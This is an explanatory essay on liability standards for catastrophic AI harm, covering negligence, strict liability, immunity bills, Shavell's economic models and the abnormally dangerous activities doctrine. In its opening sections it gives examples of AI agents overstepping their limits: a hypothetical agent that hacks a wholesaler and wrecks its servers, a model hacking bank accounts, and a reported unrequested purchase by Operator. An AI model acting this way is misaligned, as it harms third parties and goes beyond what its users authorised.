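# Liability standards for catastrophic AI risk, and whether they should depend on expert and public agreement

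## What a liability standard is, and why rare disasters strain it

A liability standard is the rule a court uses to decide whether someone who caused harm must pay for it. Under some standards the answer depends on how carefully the person behaved, while under others it is enough that their activity caused the harm. The choice of standard has become contentious for advanced artificial intelligence because some researchers and company executives warn that the technology carries catastrophic risk, meaning a small or unknown chance of mass death or of losses larger than the responsible company could pay. One question is whether a developer who had been careful should pay if its AI system caused such a disaster. Another is whether the answer depends on how many people, experts or otherwise, had expected the disaster.

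Most of the relevant law is tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. In a tort suit an injured person (the plaintiff) sues whoever is allegedly responsible (the defendant), usually for money. In the United States, state judges have built up most of this law case by case, and legislatures can change it by statute.

### What a victim must prove

In a hypothetical case, a company develops and sells an AI agent, software that plans and carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A shopkeeper tells the agent to find out what her competitors pay for stock. The agent finds a security flaw in the network of a wholesaler that has no dealings with the shopkeeper or the developer. It breaks in, copies the price lists and wrecks the servers, which the wholesaler spends $2 million replacing. The shopkeeper asked for nothing illegal and had no reason to suspect the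 agent would do this.

AI agents have already exceeded their instructions and cost people money. OpenAI's agent Operator once ordered $31 worth of eggs on its user's credit card without being told to, according to a footnote in Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. The same failure of safeguards might have let through much larger sums, according to *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

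The wholesaler could try to recover its $2 million by suing for negligence, the most common tort claim. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four things that a negligence plaintiff must ordinarily prove: that the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, that the defendant breached it, that the plaintiff suffered an injury of a kind courts recognise, and that the breach caused the injury.

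Duty is easy to establish here. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes reasonable care to anyone whose person or property their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. The injury also qualifies, but only because the agent ruined machines. If the wholesaler had lost only a week's sales, many courts would have been reluctant to hear the claim, since negligence law gives little protection against purely economic loss.

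To prove causation, the wholesaler must show that the damage would not have happened without the developer's breach, and that the connection between the two is direct enough, which usually means that the developer could have foreseen this kind of damage. Most of the argument about AI concerns the remaining element, breach.

### One accident under five standards

The table gives the likely winner in three versions of the case. In the first, the developer took reasonable care. In the second, it did not, and the wholesaler can prove it. In the third, it did not, but too little evidence survives to prove it either way.

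| Standard | Careful developer | Careless, with proof | Careless, without proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Developer | Wholesaler | Developer |
| Negligence, reversed burden of proof | Developer, if it can show its care | Wholesaler | Wholesaler |
| Product liability for defective design | Usually the developer | Usually the wholesaler | Usually the developer |
| Strict liability | Wholesaler | Wholesaler | Wholesaler |
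| Immunity | Developer | Developer, unless it was reckless | Developer |

Negligence, also called fault-based liability, makes a defendant pay only for harm that results from its failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. But in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that courts take a narrow view of what counts as a failure to take reasonable care. When the driver of an SUV runs someone over, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether he needed such a heavy car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Weil expects that courts would similarly check whether an AI developer had done the usual testing and installed the usual safeguards, but would not examine its decision to release a system that nobody fully understood.

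Van der Merwe and colleagues are more optimistic about plaintiffs' chances. In one of their examples, a user tells a model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts. They find it plausible that the developer would be liable for failing to guard against a malfunction it could arguably have foreseen. The two views differ on what counts as reasonable care, but under both, a developer that took reasonable care pays nothing and the wholesaler bears its own loss.

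Under a reversed burden of proof, fault still decides the case, but the defendant must show that it took proper care. *Some underrated reasons* (Abungu and colleagues, 2024), an essay against strict liability for AI, favours this rule and points out that it already applies to airlines after accidents. The rule matters most when evidence is missing. The developer holds the training records and test results, and if these don't show whether it took proper care, the wholesaler wins. Ramakrishnan would go part of the way, letting a jury infer carelessness from the mere fact that a model plainly malfunctioned. A more aggressive version of his proposal would shift the burden of persuasion to the developer.

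Product liability makes the commercial seller of a defective product pay for the injuries that the defect causes, and the plaintiff need not prove negligence. For defective design, though, a common test of whether there is a defect is to weigh the design's risks against its usefulness and look for a safer alternative that the maker could have chosen. A plaintiff who can show all that has come close to showing carelessness, and Abungu and colleagues conclude that proving a defect is essentially proving fault. Another test is whether the product is as safe as consumers can legitimately expect. The wholesaler would have a better chance under that test, since few people expect a price-comparison tool to wreck servers. But its claim may never reach either test, because no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product at all, according to Ramakrishnan. And if the agent had done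 its damage while the developer was using it in-house, product liability would not apply, because there would have been no sale.

Strict liability makes a defendant liable for the harm it causes, however much care it took. American courts impose it on abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly risky even when people do them with care. Weil's examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Under strict liability, the wholesaler would still have to prove that the agent did the damage, but not that the developer did anything wrong.

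Courts are slow to add to the list of such activities, so some advocates want legislatures to do it. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, would make developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) strictly liable for catastrophic harm. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously. The bill covers harm involving at least a hundred deaths, at least five hundred people with substantial injuries or illness, more than a billion dollars of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, so the wholesaler's $2 million is much too small to qualify.

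Under immunity, by contrast, a statute ensures that the developer owes nothing even if the plaintiff could prove a tort. A legislature has to create immunity because tort law applies by default and, as *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* observes, no American law exempts software from it. A bill introduced in February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would grant immunity for "critical harms", which involve at least a hundred people dead or seriously injured or at least a billion dollars of property damage. The harm must also come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by an AI without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it. Hacking would normally qualify. The developer would be immune if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a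 safety protocol and followed it, and had published a transparency report.

If the agent instead wrecked two billion dollars' worth of networks, even a perfectly careful developer would have to pay under the Future of Life Institute's bill, while a negligent one would not under the Illinois bill, provided it met the conditions. Neither bill is in force. The institute's text is a template for states to adopt, and the Illinois Senate sent its bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

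### How much, and from whom

A liability standard determines whether a defendant is liable. A legislature can decide separately how much the defendant owes and who pays, but people debating AI liability often conflate these three questions. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on liability and insurance, recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for certain uses and wider punitive damages, though a legislature could adopt any one of these without the others.

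Compensatory damages are meant to restore the victim's position before the harm, so the wholesaler would get $2 million. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 interview, Weil told Filan that American courts currently require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and that the Constitution limits their size relative to the compensatory award. A liability cap is a legal limit on the total that a defendant must pay for one accident. American nuclear plants have had one since 1957.

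These rules can matter more to a developer than the standard does. Under strict liability with a $1 million cap, the wholesaler recovers half its loss even if the developer was careful. Under negligence with no cap, it recovers its full loss if the developer was careless and nothing otherwise. Which regime is harsher depends on how often developers are careless and how large the losses are. The objection that strict liability would bankrupt AI companies is therefore partly about the amount of damages, and a cap could address that part without changing the standard.

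Deciding who should pay is harder, because one company may train a model, a second may adapt it to a particular task, and a third may sell it to a shopkeeper. In many American states, Weil explained to Filan, a plaintiff can collect the whole sum from any one liable party and leave the parties to divide it among themselves; in other states, each owes only its own share. The Future of Life Institute's bill would direct claims to frontier developers alone and exempt independent deployers and users, although they could still be sued for negligence. It would also void contract clauses that make customers reimburse the developer.

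Compensation may come from an insurer or a state fund rather than from a wrongdoer. Kirsten D'Souza of Americans for Responsible Innovation describes no-fault compensation schemes as a "net" that gives victims a swift remedy without anyone having to assign fault.

### Why rare disasters are different

Liability standards work tolerably well for car crashes and wrecked servers. Disasters that are both rare and enormous are harder to handle, partly because there is no record of past accidents. Judges and juries know what careful driving looks like because drivers have crashed so often. AI catastrophes have no comparable history, so a plaintiff can't easily point to an established precaution that the developer skipped, and the developer can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that public warnings from AI experts and from the companies themselves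 would weaken that argument in cases of misuse, though they add that courts apply foreseeability rather loosely. Precedent will also be slow to fill the gap, because most viable claims settle before judgment and a final judgment can take years or decades.

Under strict liability, a court does not have to define careful AI development after the fact. But a court or legislature must still decide whether AI development is dangerous enough to justify strict liability, and may have to do so before there has been a catastrophe to learn from.

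A large enough loss also exceeds the defendant's assets. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages, and liability does not fully deter such a defendant. In the interview with Filan, Weil estimated that the largest current insurance policies cover around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a policy of that size would cover about a thousand deaths, or somewhat more at the lower values that courts tend to use.

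Suppose that releasing a system carries a one in 10,000 chance, odds that Weil mentions, of killing a million people. At the regulators' figure, the loss would be $10 trillion and the expected loss (probability times size) $1 billion. A company with $100 billion in assets and insurance can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected bill is $10 million, one per cent of the expected harm. Switching from negligence to strict liability would not make the company bear the other 99 per cent. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms on the ground that "enormous" liability is unfair, which may reduce its expected bill further.

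The worst disasters may never lead to a lawsuit. Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable" and includes human extinction, disruption so severe that courts stop functioning, and losses too large for anyone to collect. If a company foresees only these outcomes, it has no reason to fear a damages award under any liability standard. Any legal pressure on it has to come earlier, through regulation, insurance requirements or suits over smaller accidents.

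Abungu and colleagues object to strict liability for advanced AI partly because it has not yet caused a global catastrophe and neither experts nor the public agree on the risk. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that this disagreement makes liability indispensable, because courts can make a developer pay for harm that has occurred even if people did not agree beforehand on how likely it was.

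## How economists choose between negligence and strict liability

Weil treats liability mainly as a way to change what companies do before anyone gets hurt. Economists have analysed accident law this way since the 1960s. They ask which rule leads to the lowest total of accident losses and spending on prevention, after allowing for what people gain from the risky activity. They usually set fairness aside, including the idea that a wrongdoer owes the victim compensation. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, the Harvard law professor Steven Shavell (2002) does so for convenience, while granting that people care a good deal about fairness when they think about accidents.

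### How much care is enough

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from a 1947 federal appeals case, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the loss, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Hand's P is the probability of the loss without the precaution, which works if the precaution would remove the risk entirely. Most precautions only reduce the risk, so the right comparison is B against the *fall* in probability multiplied by L. Suppose a guard rail would cut the yearly chance of a $10,000 injury from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. It would prevent $400 of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying at $300 a year but not at $450. Under Hand's wording, the owner would have to buy it at either price, because 5 per cent of $10,000 is $500.

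Few courts do this arithmetic. *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007) explains that judges typically ask the jury whether the defendant behaved as a reasonably careful person would have, and leave the lawyers free to argue about costs and benefits. Shavell claims only that people who judge someone's care roughly weigh the danger against the trouble of avoiding it, so their verdicts are about the same as if they had been trying to minimise total costs.

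In Shavell's simplest example, an accident causes a loss of 100, and the injurer (economists' word for whoever creates the risk) can take no care, moderate care or high care. The last two columns show the injurer's own expected cost under each rule, assuming courts treat moderate care as sufficient.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Injurer's cost, strict liability | Injurer's cost, negligence |
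| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is best for society. High care costs 3 more than moderate care but reduces expected losses by only another 2. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both care and accidents, so its costs are the same as society's and it chooses moderate care. Under negligence, it also chooses moderate care, because that is the cheapest way to avoid liability. If only the level of care matters and courts make no mistakes, economists have no reason to prefer either rule.

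Courts need much more information to apply negligence, though. Under strict liability, a court has to establish the size of the loss and who caused it. Under negligence, it must also determine how much care the defendant took and how much would have been worthwhile, which means knowing what each possible precaution would have cost and how well it would have worked.

Courts' mistakes about care can make injurers too careful as well as too careless. In a variant of the example, high care costs 5 and leaves a 9 per cent chance of an accident. Shavell supposes that courts misjudge a defendant's care by one level a third of the time, in either direction where there is room, and by two levels 5 per cent of the time. An injurer who takes moderate care now risks being wrongly found negligent and has an expected cost of 6.3. High care lowers the expected cost to 5.45, so injurers overspend on care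 to protect themselves. If injurers can predict that courts will overlook a particular precaution, they skip it. Shavell thinks that errors about the right level of care may matter especially for professionals and for firms using new technology. Strict liability avoids the problem because courts do not have to judge the defendant's care.

### How much of the activity to carry on

The number of accidents depends on how much of a dangerous activity people do, as well as how carefully they do it. A driver can reduce the risk of an accident by slowing down for corners or by driving less. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separated these two factors and showed that negligence, even when courts apply it perfectly, gives injurers no reason to limit how much of the activity they do.

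In the model, x is the injurer's level of care and y is the level of activity, such as miles driven. The benefit of the activity to the injurer, after subtracting the cost of care, is a(x, y). Each unit of activity causes expected accident losses of l(x), which fall as care rises. Social welfare is therefore

W = a(x, y) − y × l(x)

Under strict liability, the injurer receives the benefit and pays for the accidents, so its payoff is the same as society's, a(x, y) − y × l(x). The injurer therefore does best by choosing the combination of care and activity that is best for society.

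Under negligence the injurer takes the care that courts require, x̄, and then owes nothing. Its payoff is

a(x̄, y)

The second term, y × l(x̄), has dropped out because the victims bear the accident losses. The injurer therefore keeps increasing y until it gains nothing more from the activity itself.

Shavell's 2002 chapters put numbers on this. Each round of the activity costs 3 in care and causes expected harm of 10.

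| Rounds | Benefit | Benefit less care (injurer's payoff, negligence) | Benefit less care and harm (injurer's payoff, strict liability, and social welfare) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 37 | 27 |
| 2 | 60 | 54 | 34 |
| 3 | 69 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 71 | 59 | 19 |

A third round is worth 9 to the injurer and costs it 3 in care, so under negligence it goes ahead. The third round also imposes expected harm of 10 on other people, which leaves society 4 worse off. Under strict liability the injurer stops after two rounds.

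For a company, the effect works through prices. If careful taxi firms owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, competition keeps fares too low to cover those injuries, and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, the fare includes the expected cost of the injuries, and some passengers travel another way.

Weil's complaint that courts don't question a driver's choice of an SUV concerns the same gap. For an AI developer, the activity level includes whether to release a model, how widely, and how soon to train a more capable one. According to Shavell, courts stay out of such decisions because they would have to judge the benefits, and so decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. A court may still find someone negligent for engaging in an activity at all if the danger is great and the benefit obviously small, such as driving down a narrow,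 icy mountain road for no good reason. Frontier AI would be hard to fit into that exception because its benefits are potentially very large and there is no agreement on how large.

The same logic applies to anything else courts leave out when they define reasonable care. Shavell's most relevant example is safety research. To decide whether a firm did enough of it, a court must reconstruct what the firm could have investigated years earlier, how likely that research was to succeed and what it would have cost. A firm that expects courts never to learn of an opportunity may ignore it. It may even have a reason to avoid preliminary research, which could produce evidence that a safer design was within reach. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that strict liability would likewise reward AI developers for finding new safety practices, not just for following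 established ones. The argument is stronger for AI than for most industries because no established practice yet makes very capable systems reliably safe.

Strict liability has a matching weakness when victims can also affect the risk. If pedestrians know that drivers will compensate them in full, they have less reason to stay off busy roads. Courts can discourage carelessness by refusing damages to careless victims, but they won't consider whether a victim should have gone for a walk at all. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done can always give both sides the right incentives about how much to engage in their activities. Each side would have to bear the whole loss, and a payment from one to the other can't make both bear it.

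The better rule is therefore the one that controls whichever activity matters more. Shavell thinks this helps explain why the law imposes strict liability on people who keep wild animals or use explosives. They are doing something unusual and dangerous, while their victims are going about their ordinary lives. He has since argued, in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), that American courts should apply strict liability to common dangerous activities too. A wholesaler whose servers an AI agent wrecks, or a city that suffers an engineered epidemic, is in much the same position as someone living near a blasting site. The case for strict liability is weaker when the victim is a business that knowingly gave an unreliable agent access to its own bank account. Sykes warns that theory alone rarely shows which rule is better.

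### When the company cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) dropped the assumption that injurers can pay for all the harm they cause. He imagined an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Because the company can lose only its assets, it may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may spend too little on making it safe.

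A firm that spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x). The accident causes a loss L, and the firm has assets A. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, a firm that cares only about its average costs minimises x + p(x)A, because it can't pay out more than its assets. If A is much smaller than L, the firm takes too little care, and if A is small enough, it takes none.

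Under negligence, a firm can avoid paying damages entirely by taking the care that society wants, while under strict liability extra care only makes a ruinous judgment less likely. Shavell showed that this stronger incentive can lead a firm to take the right amount of care even when its assets are less than the loss, at levels of wealth where strict liability would lead it to take too little.

A hypothetical company has $50 billion, and its operations carry a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A precaution costing $40 million a year would halve that chance. Everyone, including the courts, knows these figures.

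The precaution reduces the expected loss from $1 billion a year to $500 million. Society gains $500 million for an outlay of $40 million, and under the Hand formula a company that omits the precaution is clearly negligent. The company's own expected costs, however, depend on the rule and on what it can pay:

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability, if the company could pay in full | $1,000 million | $540 million |
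| Strict liability, with $50 billion | $50 million | $65 million |
| Negligence, with $50 billion | $50 million | $40 million |

Under strict liability, the company can lose only its $50 billion, so its expected payment is $50 million a year without the precaution and $25 million with it. The precaution would cost $40 million and save the company only $25 million, so the company skips it. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the company from liability, which saves it the full $50 million, so it takes the precaution. For this precaution, at least, negligence is the better rule, although strict liability is usually preferred.

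Under strict liability, the company would buy a precaution like this only if it cost less than $25 million. Under negligence, it would pay up to $50 million, so the choice of rule changes its decision only between those two prices. The precaution is worth buying for society at any price up to $500 million. If the price is $40 million, the company would buy it under strict liability only with more than $80 billion in assets, and under negligence only with more than $40 billion. Negligence does better than strict liability here, but under either rule the company would skip most of the precautions worth taking.

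The advantage also depends on a judge or jury recognising, after the disaster, that the company should have taken this precaution, and on the company expecting them to. If the company thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a court would find it negligent, its expected payment for skipping the precaution is $35 million, so it still skips it. It takes the precaution only if it puts the chance above 80 per cent. A chance that high might be realistic for a missing smoke alarm, but it seems optimistic for a choice between two ways of training a neural network.

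Later economists have questioned how general Shavell's result is. He treated care as effort, which the injurer bears even if it goes bankrupt. But when a firm spends cash on safety, it spends money it would have lost anyway in a disaster. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* concludes that when care costs money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence. This effect is tiny in the example. With the precaution in place, there is only a 1 in 2,000 chance that the company would have lost the $40 million anyway, which lowers the precaution's effective cost by $20,000. The effect would matter more for smaller firms with frequent accidents. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, also dispute the conventional view and describe circumstances in which negligence may do better than strict liability, worse, or equally well.

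Negligence also does not solve the problem of activity levels. Even with the $40 million precaution, the company imposes an expected loss of $500 million a year, so its operations are worthwhile only if their benefits exceed $540 million. Under negligence, the company will operate if it expects to make more than $40 million before paying for the precaution. Under strict liability, it will skip the precaution and operate if it expects to make more than $50 million. If it would make $100 million and nobody else benefits, it will operate under both rules, even though society would be better off if it stopped. In Shavell's 1980 model, strict liability was better because it made injurers stop before their activity did more harm than good, but a company that can pay only a twentieth of the damage has largely lost that incentive.

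This complicates proposals to reserve strict liability for the largest disasters. The ordinary arguments for strict liability apply to a disaster near the billion-dollar threshold in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, because a large developer could pay for it. Those arguments are much weaker for a trillion-dollar disaster, where a developer might have less reason to buy a particular precaution under the model bill than under a negligence rule.

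### Liability or regulation

If neither negligence nor strict liability can make a company take a $1 trillion risk seriously, a government could order it to take precautions. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that determine whether liability or regulation better controls a risk: whether the injurer or the regulator knows more about it, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

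If a company understands its own risks better than officials do, it is better to hold it liable for accidents and let it decide how to prevent them. Weil thinks this applies to AI because developers understand their models better than any agency does. He adds that no regulator could currently write rules, short of a ban, that would make arbitrarily capable systems safe. But a developer's knowledge helps other people only if the developer has a reason to use it. The $50 billion company knew exactly what its precaution would achieve and still skipped it under strict liability.

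The main argument for regulation is that injurers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. An agency can order a precaution or stop an activity without relying on damages the injurer can't pay. Shavell's 2002 chapters list other remedies, including criminal penalties, liability for a wealthier party that controls the injurer, and minimum assets for anyone engaging in the activity. A minimum of $1 trillion would exclude nearly every AI developer. Compulsory insurance has a similar problem if no insurer can cover the loss.

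Any liability rule deters injurers less when they are unlikely to be sued. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace than those of climate change, where nobody can link a particular flood to a particular power station. He concedes that some harms would still escape liability. In one of his examples, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI speeds up in response, and its next system causes harm. Meta contributed to the accident, but Weil thinks no court could plausibly make it pay.

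Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts and lawyers get involved only after an accident, while a regulator has to supervise careful and careless firms alike. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI, since an agency would have only a few companies to watch.

These factors leave a strong case for liability when a developer could pay for the losses, but they point towards regulation when losses would far exceed its assets. In the 1983 working-paper version of his article, Shavell concluded that the law should place important direct constraints on activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he found that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information,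 and liability falls short because injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay, so each can make up for some of the other's failures.

Van der Merwe and colleagues and Weil all want to combine tort law with regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues would use tort law mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, while Weil would make it the main tool. To deal with defendants' inability to pay for a catastrophe, Weil would raise damages for smaller accidents that might have been catastrophic.

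### The probability in the formula

In Shavell's models of care, the injurer and a court applying negligence both know how much each precaution would reduce the chance of an accident. This is a reasonable simplification for car crashes, but not for AI catastrophes. Weil calls estimating their likelihood "a formidable epistemic challenge", though he points out that regulators face the same challenge and have to make their estimates before anything has gone wrong.

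Negligence and strict liability use the probability of a disaster at different points. Under strict liability, only the developer has to estimate it, to decide how much to spend on safety. An overconfident developer may spend too little, with nobody to correct the mistake until after a disaster.

Under negligence, the court also needs the probability of disaster to decide whether a missing precaution was worth its cost. The developer must then predict the court's estimate as well as make its own. If the two differ, the developer and the court can disagree about whether the $40 million precaution was worth taking. At a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, it prevents expected harm of more than twelve times its cost. At 1 in 100,000, it costs eight times as much as the expected harm it prevents, so a developer that skipped it would have taken reasonable care. If experts offer a wide range of estimates,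 economists need models of ambiguity (uncertainty about the probability itself) to predict what a developer would do.

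## When the law calls an activity abnormally dangerous

Before an American court holds a company strictly liable for a dangerous activity, a judge must decide that the activity is dangerous enough to qualify. So the court still has to consider the probability of a disaster, but it does so earlier, and it considers frontier AI development in general instead of one company's precautions.

### From a flooded mine to a two-part test

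The doctrine goes back to an English case about a flood, *Rylands v Fletcher*. Mill owners hired contractors to build a reservoir, and its water broke into a disused mine shaft and ran through old passages into a neighbour's mine. Boston (1999), in *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity*, explains that the contractors had probably been negligent but the mill owners had not, because they didn't know the old coal workings were there. The mill owners still had to pay. Justice Blackburn wrote that someone who keeps on his land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords upheld the ruling in 1868, though Lord Cairns confined it to "non-natural" uses of land.

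Blackburn's reasoning depended on what the landowner knew about the thing he kept, not on what other people thought of it. The mill owners knew that a large body of water does damage if it escapes, and they lost the case even though they did not know what route the water would take.

American courts were slow to accept the rule. New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey rejected it in the 1870s, and it took until the 1930s for close to half the states to adopt some version. In 1938 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, included a version in its first Restatement of Torts. Restatements summarise the common law, and courts often follow them but don't have to. The 1938 version applied strict liability to "ultrahazardous" activities, meaning those that were not in common use and carried a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate.

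The Second Restatement, issued in 1977, changed the name to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Section 520 lists six factors for judges to consider: how high the risk of harm is, how great the harm is likely to be, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how uncommon the activity is, whether its location is inappropriate, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Section 20 of the Third Restatement sets only two conditions for calling an activity abnormally dangerous. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. *Strict Liability*, a set of teaching materials from Lewis & Clark Law School, reproduces the section and includes a hypothetical about a farmer who burns straw off his fields. Even when farmers take every reasonable precaution,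 about one in ten such fires escapes, and an escaped fire is likely to do substantial damage next door.

The Third Restatement deliberately omits the activity's social value as a direct factor. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, quotes its comment that this value "is not a direct factor". Under the Second Restatement, an AI developer could argue against strict liability on the ground that its models might cure diseases. Under the Third, that argument should not help it directly. Value may still matter indirectly, because the Third Restatement also states that people worry less about whether an activity is acceptable once it has become common and normal.

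Judges may still count an activity's usefulness against strict liability. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that he doubts judges will hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they think the technology benefits society. His prediction fits the Second Restatement better than the Third, but Boston found that the Second's value factor almost never decided cases.

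Under the Second Restatement, the judge, not the jury, decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. An appeals court can then decide the question again without deferring to the trial judge. In an AI case, experts who disagreed about the danger would therefore have to persuade judges, possibly in more than one court.

### One chemical spill, two opinions

In January 1979 the chemical company American Cyanamid loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, which is flammable and highly toxic, into a leased railway tank car. A week later the car leaked in a rail yard in the Chicago suburbs. About 3,000 people had to leave their homes, according to the trial court's 1987 opinion in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* The state ordered the railway that owned the yard to clean up. The cleanup cost the railway $981,000, and it sued Cyanamid.

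The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable. Posner (1990) reversed that decision on appeal in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co.* To show how the six factors should work, he used an 1822 case in which a balloonist landed in a New York vegetable garden and a crowd trampled the vegetables while rushing to help him. The balloonist had to pay for the damage, though he had not been careless. The table draws on Sykes's account of how each judge applied the factors.

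| Factor | Balloon landing (Posner) | Chemical spill (trial judge) | Chemical spill (Posner) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk of some harm | Yes | Yes | Negligible if the tank car is well maintained |
| Great harm likely | Yes, the balloon could have hit the crowd | Yes | Many chemicals that travel by rail are at least as hazardous |
| Care cannot eliminate the risk | Yes, nobody could steer precisely | Yes, not completely | No, somebody's carelessness caused the leak |
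| Uncommon activity | Yes | Yes, few people ship 20,000 gallons | Not applied |
| Wrong place | Yes, a crowded city | Yes, beside homes | No, rail hubs are in cities and detours add risk |
| Dangers outweigh value | Yes, it was only recreation | Yes | Not directly applied |

Posner thought the first question was whether care could prevent the accident. If it can, there is no reason to replace negligence with strict liability. Strict liability is useful when more care wouldn't help but the company could move the activity, change it or do less of it. This is the activity-level argument from Shavell's models. For an AI developer, "moving" the activity might mean testing an agent on computers with no internet connection.

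Posner also doubted that the railway had sued the right company, since Cyanamid had shipped the chemical but not carried it. He described abnormal danger as "a property not of substances, but of activities". A developer that licenses its model to other businesses could similarly argue that it only supplied something that someone else put to a dangerous use.

Posner's opinion is standard reading in American law schools, but it has critics. Sykes thinks the result was sensible but the Restatement's factors are a poor guide to when strict liability is useful. He would have preferred to dismiss the claim because the railway was in the same business and had accepted the risk. *Why Indiana Harbor Is the Worst Torts Decision in American History* (2023) blames the opinion for leading courts to avoid strict liability even when a business imposes high risks on outsiders.

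Posner can't be the whole explanation, though. Boston reviewed roughly 100 decisions from the 35 years before 1999 and found that plaintiffs rarely won. By then, the doctrine had been shrinking for about two decades. Judges repeatedly concluded that reasonable care could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, although section 520 refers to *eliminating* it. They also tended to define the activity broadly. For example, care can't make a leaking underground petrol tank safe, but a judge who defines the activity as storing petrol underground can conclude that sound tanks solve the problem.

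The outcome of an AI case could easily also depend on how the activity is described. A judge will have little trouble finding that careful people do it safely if the activity is "developing software", but the developer has a much harder argument to make if it is "running autonomous agents with advanced hacking skills on machines that can reach the internet".

Safety regulation might also hurt plaintiffs. Boston found that courts cite regulation as a reason to apply negligence rather than strict liability, since rules for handling a danger suggest that care can control it. A state that passed AI safety rules without mentioning liability might therefore make it harder for victims to win under this doctrine.

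### Did anyone have to agree about the danger?

Neither section 520 nor section 20 mentions agreement among experts or the public, but judges may rely on it without saying so.

Blasting is the Third Restatement's standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity. The law imposes strict liability for it because it stays highly risky even when people do it carefully. Nobody seriously disputes that explosives are dangerous, which must make the judge's job easier. General agreement is good evidence of the risk, but a court could also rely on accident records or expert testimony.

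The owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for injuries it causes. The rule covers any category of animal that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to hurt someone unless restrained. If a man leads a tame bear down the road and it mauls somebody, he has to pay, even if he was careful and everyone thought the bear was gentle. A dog's owner, by contrast, is strictly liable only if he knew or had reason to know that the particular dog was unusually dangerous, regardless of what the neighbours knew.

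Bears are an imperfect comparison for frontier AI. People have centuries of experience with bears, so courts can treat the whole category as dangerous without investigating each case. Nobody has comparable experience with very capable AI systems, so a court would have to examine the evidence.

In *Indiana Harbor* the parties disagreed about the danger. Cyanamid argued that the chemical was generally safe to ship because so much of it travelled every year without incident. The trial judge imposed strict liability anyway because he thought the risk of serious harm was great "even if the likelihood of a spill was small", in the words of ELR's summary of the 1987 ruling. Posner reversed him because he thought care could prevent spills, not because opinion was divided. But he did treat people's perception of danger as a clue, remarking that they are unlikely to regard the hazards of a very common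 activity as great.

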